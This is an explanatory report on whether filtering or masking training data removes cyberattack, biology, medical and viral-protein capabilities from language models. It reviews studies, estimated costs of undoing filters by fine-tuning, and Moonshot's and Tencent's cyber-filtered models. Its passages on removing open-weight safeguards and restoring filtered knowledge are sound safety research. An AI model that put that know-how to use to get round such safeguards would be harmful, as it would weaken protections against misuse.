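The result clearly shows a model using information it rarely writes down. However, these questions already contained the names, and the score counts only how often the model repeated one in an ordinary answer. Wang and colleagues leave testing SLUNG's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, to future work with longer training. Until someone has tried hard to extract the names, the experiment is evidence of what the model tends to write, but only weak evidence of what it can write.

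### From insults to malicious code

The same problem is more serious for toxic language. Writing an insult takes no special skill, so a model that writes fluent English could probably produce one if pushed. Writing malware takes skill as well as willingness, because the program has to run. The toxicity experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether masking could leave a capable model unable to write attacks. They also used a small model, and a larger one might learn more about producing a text just from reading it.

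Deciding which tokens to mask is also harder for a malicious program. A classifier can flag an insulting sentence by its words, but much of a malicious program is ordinary steps, such as opening a file or repeating an instruction. An unlikelihood loss on the whole program would penalise these steps too, and the slightly worse predictions on clean Reddit text suggest that a model might then become worse at harmless programming. Masking the whole program instead would avoid this penalty.

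Many malicious programs online come with an explanation. If a developer masked the loss on the code but trained the model normally on the surrounding text, the model would learn to use the code to predict the explanation, which might well help it recognise similar attacks. It would also learn to write such explanations, which could serve as partial specifications for new malware.

Masking malicious code also leaves the model's training on harmless code unchanged. A language model that reads attacks without learning to predict them, but learns to write millions of ordinary programs, would be much like the programmer who has never written malware. Its general programming skill could be enough to write simple attacks.

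## What filtering removes from a language model

When a developer filters malicious programs and descriptions of attacks out of a language model's training text, the model's exposure to attacks falls by definition. Its ability to produce attacks may fall too, but the model might still learn enough from the remaining text to produce them. To find out, the developer has to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare how well they produce attacks.

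Researchers have made such comparisons for biology, medicine, weapons and proteins. The evidence on cyberattacks is mainly companies' own figures, so predicting the effect of a cyber filter requires extrapolating from other subjects.

### Biology text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For another, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from their blocklist, without using the text classifier to keep harmless ones. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. They then repeated some of the remaining text so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

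The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average, and the unfiltered model scored about 50%. Filtering suppressed this knowledge about as well as the best methods that developers apply after training, and the researchers found no loss on unrelated tests.

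Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning on harmful text, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This is probably because later safeguards mostly hide knowledge that is still in the model, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, because the filter had removed particular facts but not the general ability to read a text and apply it. None of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both supplied the information in the prompt and fine-tuned the model.

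### Medical text, token by token

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology. They chose medicine because the models they could train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They expressed the result as a compute slowdown, which compares the training compute of a filtered model with that of an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally well.

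Suppose a filtered model needs 1,000 units of computation to reach a loss of 3.5 on medical text, and an unfiltered model needs only 10. The slowdown is 1,000/10, or 100. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents gave about 30.

Filters that remove whole documents miss medical sentences in documents about other things, and a language model can learn a surprising amount from those sentences. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an earlier language model that learned basic French from occasional quotations in its English training documents. A cyber filter that removed only documents devoted to hacking might similarly leave a lot of attack code in ordinary bug reports.

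The 7,000-fold slowdown measures only how well a model predicts text, so Rathi and Radford also asked their largest models questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The models also answered commonly searched health questions. Another language model graded the token-filtered models' answers as four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's, and ten times less correct.

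### Weapons text and the choice of filter

The effect was much smaller at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on four-option questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues left for future work the question of how much of the lost accuracy fine-tuning or prompting could restore.

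The unfiltered model knew relatively little about weapons, so the filter had little to remove. The choice of filter also mattered. Chen and colleagues first compared filters on documents written by a language model. A large language model with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller one fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when they filtered real training data with the small model and used the large one to double-check its decisions, the language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. Malware classifiers trained in a sandbox failed on users' machines for a similar reason.

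Another filter detected harmful text using a model trained to produce it. This "canary" language model was trained on harmful documents, and the filter flagged any document that the canary predicted much better than an ordinary model did. In this comparison, the method did not beat the small fine-tuned classifier, which had learned only to label documents as harmful or not.

### Viral proteins and the price of undoing a filter

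The most detailed study of how to undo a filter concerns protein language models, which treat a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids and learn by filling in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

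The models became worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins, and the larger ones also became worse at ranking viral mutations by their effect. In the largest model, the correlation between these rankings and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124 on average. Most of that loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had also found. Both filtered and unfiltered models improved with size, but the unfiltered ones improved faster. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered model's rankings of viral mutations 36% as much as the unfiltered model's.

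Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they predicted viral proteins as well as unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much computation this took. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The costs for the two smaller models are calculated at the price the researchers used for the largest.

| Parameters | Computation to recover | Approximate cost |
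|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens is a lot compared with what it takes to break other safeguards, but it costs very little compared with training a model. These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. For malware, the data would be a weak obstacle because anyone can download millions of samples, though explanations of how they work might be harder to collect.

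*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It correctly argues that users cannot reactivate a capability that a model never learned, but they can teach the model that capability, and for the models above this would take little training. The paper recommends combining filtering with other defences.

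The cost of recovery rises with model size. If it rose only in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model a thousand times larger than the largest protein model would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000. That would deter most individuals but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested and assumes that language models behave like protein models.

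### Whether filtering also removes recognition

The protein tests measure how well a model interprets viral proteins more than how well it designs them. In one test, Maiwald and colleagues trained a simple probe on the models' internal numbers to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The probe's precision on viral proteins was 2.8 percentage points lower for the largest filtered model than for the unfiltered one. In the earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text also made language models worse at identifying it. A language model trained without text about attacks may therefore be worse at understanding an attack that a user shows it.

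Rathi and Radford's results on refusal seem to suggest the opposite. When the models were trained to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models did so better than the unfiltered one. They had lost most of their medical knowledge but evidently could still tell that a question was medical.

Refusing a question may require less knowledge than identifying an insult, which can depend on tone and context. To refuse, a model only has to recognise the subject, much as a malware classifier labels a file without explaining it. If so, a language model trained on data filtered to remove cyber material could learn to refuse requests for ransomware but still be poor at explaining what a suspicious script does.

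None of these four studies tested malware recognition before and after filtering. Chen and colleagues tested their models on code, but measured only how well the models predicted it. A direct test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same unfamiliar programs and score their verdicts separately from their explanations. It would also need harmless programs, because a model trained without text about attacks might flag anything unusual.

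### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. According to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning environments but kept the model's general coding skills. In a reinforcement-learning environment, a model attempts a task, software checks the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

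Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on an internal benchmark that involves finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate was twice as high with the safety measures (19.0% versus 9.5%), but the model still succeeded at about four-fifths of the test. Nobody had independently verified the figures when Moonshot published them.

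The benchmark combines two skills, so the overall score cannot show which one the model lost. Suppose the unfiltered version finds 95% of the flaws and exploits 95% of those it finds, for a score of about 90%. Either of these filtered versions would score about 81%:

| Version | Flaws found | Found flaws exploited | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse at finding flaws | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| Worse at exploiting them | 95% | 85% | 81% |

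A company that wants to repair its own software would much prefer the model that is worse at exploiting flaws, because that model could still find them. Other tests suggest that a model can have one of these skills without the other. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, describes a model that could reproduce some vulnerabilities but got no further towards a working exploit until its developers fine-tuned it. Even then it did not reach the most advanced levels of the test.

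Kimi K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, on Moonshot's benchmark. The newer model presumably benefited from other improvements, so this doesn't show that the filter had no effect. Comparing models from different companies has the same problem, because they may differ in size, training data and much else. The version that scored 90.5% is a much better comparison, though how good depends on how similar it was to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

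The US standards agency NIST has published a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. It also did much worse than the leading models at developing exploits. Repeating these tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro would show how it compares with K3, but the testers would also need the unfiltered version to measure the filter's effect.

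### Withholding practice

Moonshot removed both text and practice tasks. A model learns from text to predict what an author wrote, but through practice it may find attack methods that nobody has written down.

If a developer withheld the attack tasks but kept the text about attacks, the model would be trained on descriptions of attacks and practice predicting attack code, but no training would reward it for carrying out an attack. If the developer instead removed the text and kept the tasks, the model could learn to attack by trial and error. It would still be exposed to some attack material, because the practice environments would contain vulnerable programs and the model's own earlier attempts.

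Training four versions would separate the effects of the text and the tasks: one with both, one with only the text, one with only the tasks, and one with neither. Moonshot's two published scores correspond at best to the versions with both and with neither. If most of the 9.5-point loss came from withholding the tasks, the result would provide little evidence about the effect of filtering text.

It is also unclear how much text Moonshot removed. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber material from the mid-training data, which is used after the main stage of pretraining. If Moonshot filtered only that data, Kimi K3.1 Pro may already have been trained on a great deal of text about attacks, and the filter would have reduced its exposure but come nowhere near eliminating it.

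### Hy4 and defensive material

Tencent, another Chinese company, released its open-weight model Hy4 in November 2026. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company limited the cybersecurity data in the model's training to "defensive" content. It filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

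Reverse engineering is an odd skill to count as offensive, because malware analysts depend on it too, not just attackers looking for software flaws. Removing it may make Hy4 worse at explaining malware, even if the model can still roughly classify files as malicious or benign. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. They give no test results, so it is hard to know whether the defensive improvement includes malware analysis.

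Material that looks defensive can also teach a model what it warns against. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a small single-author study, trained a language model on insecure code presented in different ways. It then prompted the model for new programs, such as database queries and login checks, and measured how many contained the flaws from the training code. The figure below for the untrained model is calculated from the study's ratios.

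| Training material | Outputs with the flaws |
|---|---|
| None | about 17% |
| Insecure code without comment | 83.3% |
| The same kind of code with a warning not to use it | 76.7% |
| Documentation about the flaws | 33.3% |
| Indirect descriptions | 23.3% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference. This is to be expected, because the language-modelling loss rewards a model for predicting the insecure code whatever the surrounding text says about it. The model learned much less from documentation without working code, but it still learned something.

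The study doesn't show that warnings about malware teach a model to write malware, because writing an insecure login page is different from attacking one. But a filter that keeps a security article because its purpose is defensive also keeps any attack code quoted in it.

### Whether programming skill makes up for the missing text

Filtering material about cyberattacks out of training data may have little effect, because much of an attack is ordinary programming. A filter that removes facts about a virus may leave a model with no way to work them out, because finding them takes laboratory experiments. But a model that can program and run code can test its own ideas for an attack. It can also look for mistakes in a program's source code when given the code in a prompt, even if it has never read about a previous attack on that program.

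Moonshot tried to preserve general coding skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its score on the cyber benchmark. This is consistent with the view that a model can rebuild cyber skills from ordinary programming. But incomplete filtering would produce the same result, especially if the model had read about attacks during pretraining.

*Feyospace-v1* provides some evidence on the other side. It compares related models before and after additional training on coding, using capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. The effect of the training ranged from a large loss to a clear improvement, depending on whether the material taught the kind of reasoning that the exercises needed. Getting better at programming therefore doesn't always make a model better at hacking. These models had presumably read about attacks during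 pretraining, though, so the comparison doesn't show what a fully filtered model could do.

The protein experiment tested more directly whether permitted data can make up for missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The correlation between its rankings of viral mutations and the laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the non-viral data made up for only part of what the filter had removed.

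A model might still relearn how to write simple malware after filtering, because such malware overlaps heavily with ordinary programs. But some exploits depend on details of how a computer manages memory, and a filter might remove much of the text that explains them. Filtering may therefore do more to prevent sophisticated attacks than simple malware, the opposite of what stopping amateurs would require. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities.

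The evidence that filtering slows relearning concerns knowledge that the filter removed. Restoring biology knowledge took far more fine-tuning in filtered models than in models with safeguards added later, and Rathi and Radford found their medical filter ten times as robust as a leading method for making a trained model forget. But if a model's programming skill already allows it to write simple ransomware, an attacker doesn't need to restore any knowledge to get that ransomware.

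### Three ways to keep recognition

A developer who wants a language model that can help with malware but not write it has at least three options. The table shows what the model would probably keep and lose under each. No study has compared them on malware.

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the text and add a separate malware classifier | Verdicts on suspicious files | Explanations, unless something else supplies them |
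| Filter the text and supply security material in the prompt | Some explanations, when the material covers the attack | Attackers can supply the same material |
| Keep the text but mask the loss on attack code | More of the model's understanding of attacks | The model may still learn enough to write them |

Adding a classifier is the least speculative option, since malware classifiers already exist. The language model could pass a suspicious file to the classifier and report the verdict. But it would have trouble explaining that verdict, and the classifier would still have the usual problems with concept drift and unfamiliar malware. Someone else would have to label new files, because a language model that knows little about attacks would label them poorly.

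Users of an open-weight model could remove the malware classifier. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can easily disable additions that serve as guards, such as a classifier that screens users' requests. But removing a malware classifier wouldn't help the language model write an attack. The user would only lose a way to detect malware.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous biology when someone supplies it in the prompt. The same weakness might let a filtered model use a security manual to interpret a suspicious program. The manual could include attacks discovered after training, which would help with concept drift. A manual may not replace practice, though. Somebody who has just read a textbook on reverse engineering is not yet a malware analyst, and a model trained on little text about the subject may have a similar difficulty.

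This design works best when the developer controls access to the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can choose the reference material and refuse requests to turn it into an attack. If users can download the weights, they can supply any material they like. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, complements filtering when the information is in the prompt. But circuit breaking is applied after pretraining, and it failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied information. It might also interfere with a defender's use of the same material.

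Masking the loss keeps the most material for recognition, and it gave promising results in the toxicity experiments. But Rathi and Radford point out that the model may form a meaningful internal representation of the unwanted material. That representation would help a defender recognize attacks, but an attacker could also build on it, so a masked model might need less fine-tuning than a filtered one before it could write attacks.

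Developers could also try to put the dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that confine it to a small share of the parameters. The developer can then give trusted malware analysts the complete model, which can explain attacks and probably write them. The public version would omit those parameters and have some of the same gaps as a filtered model. According to Tse and colleagues, developers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.
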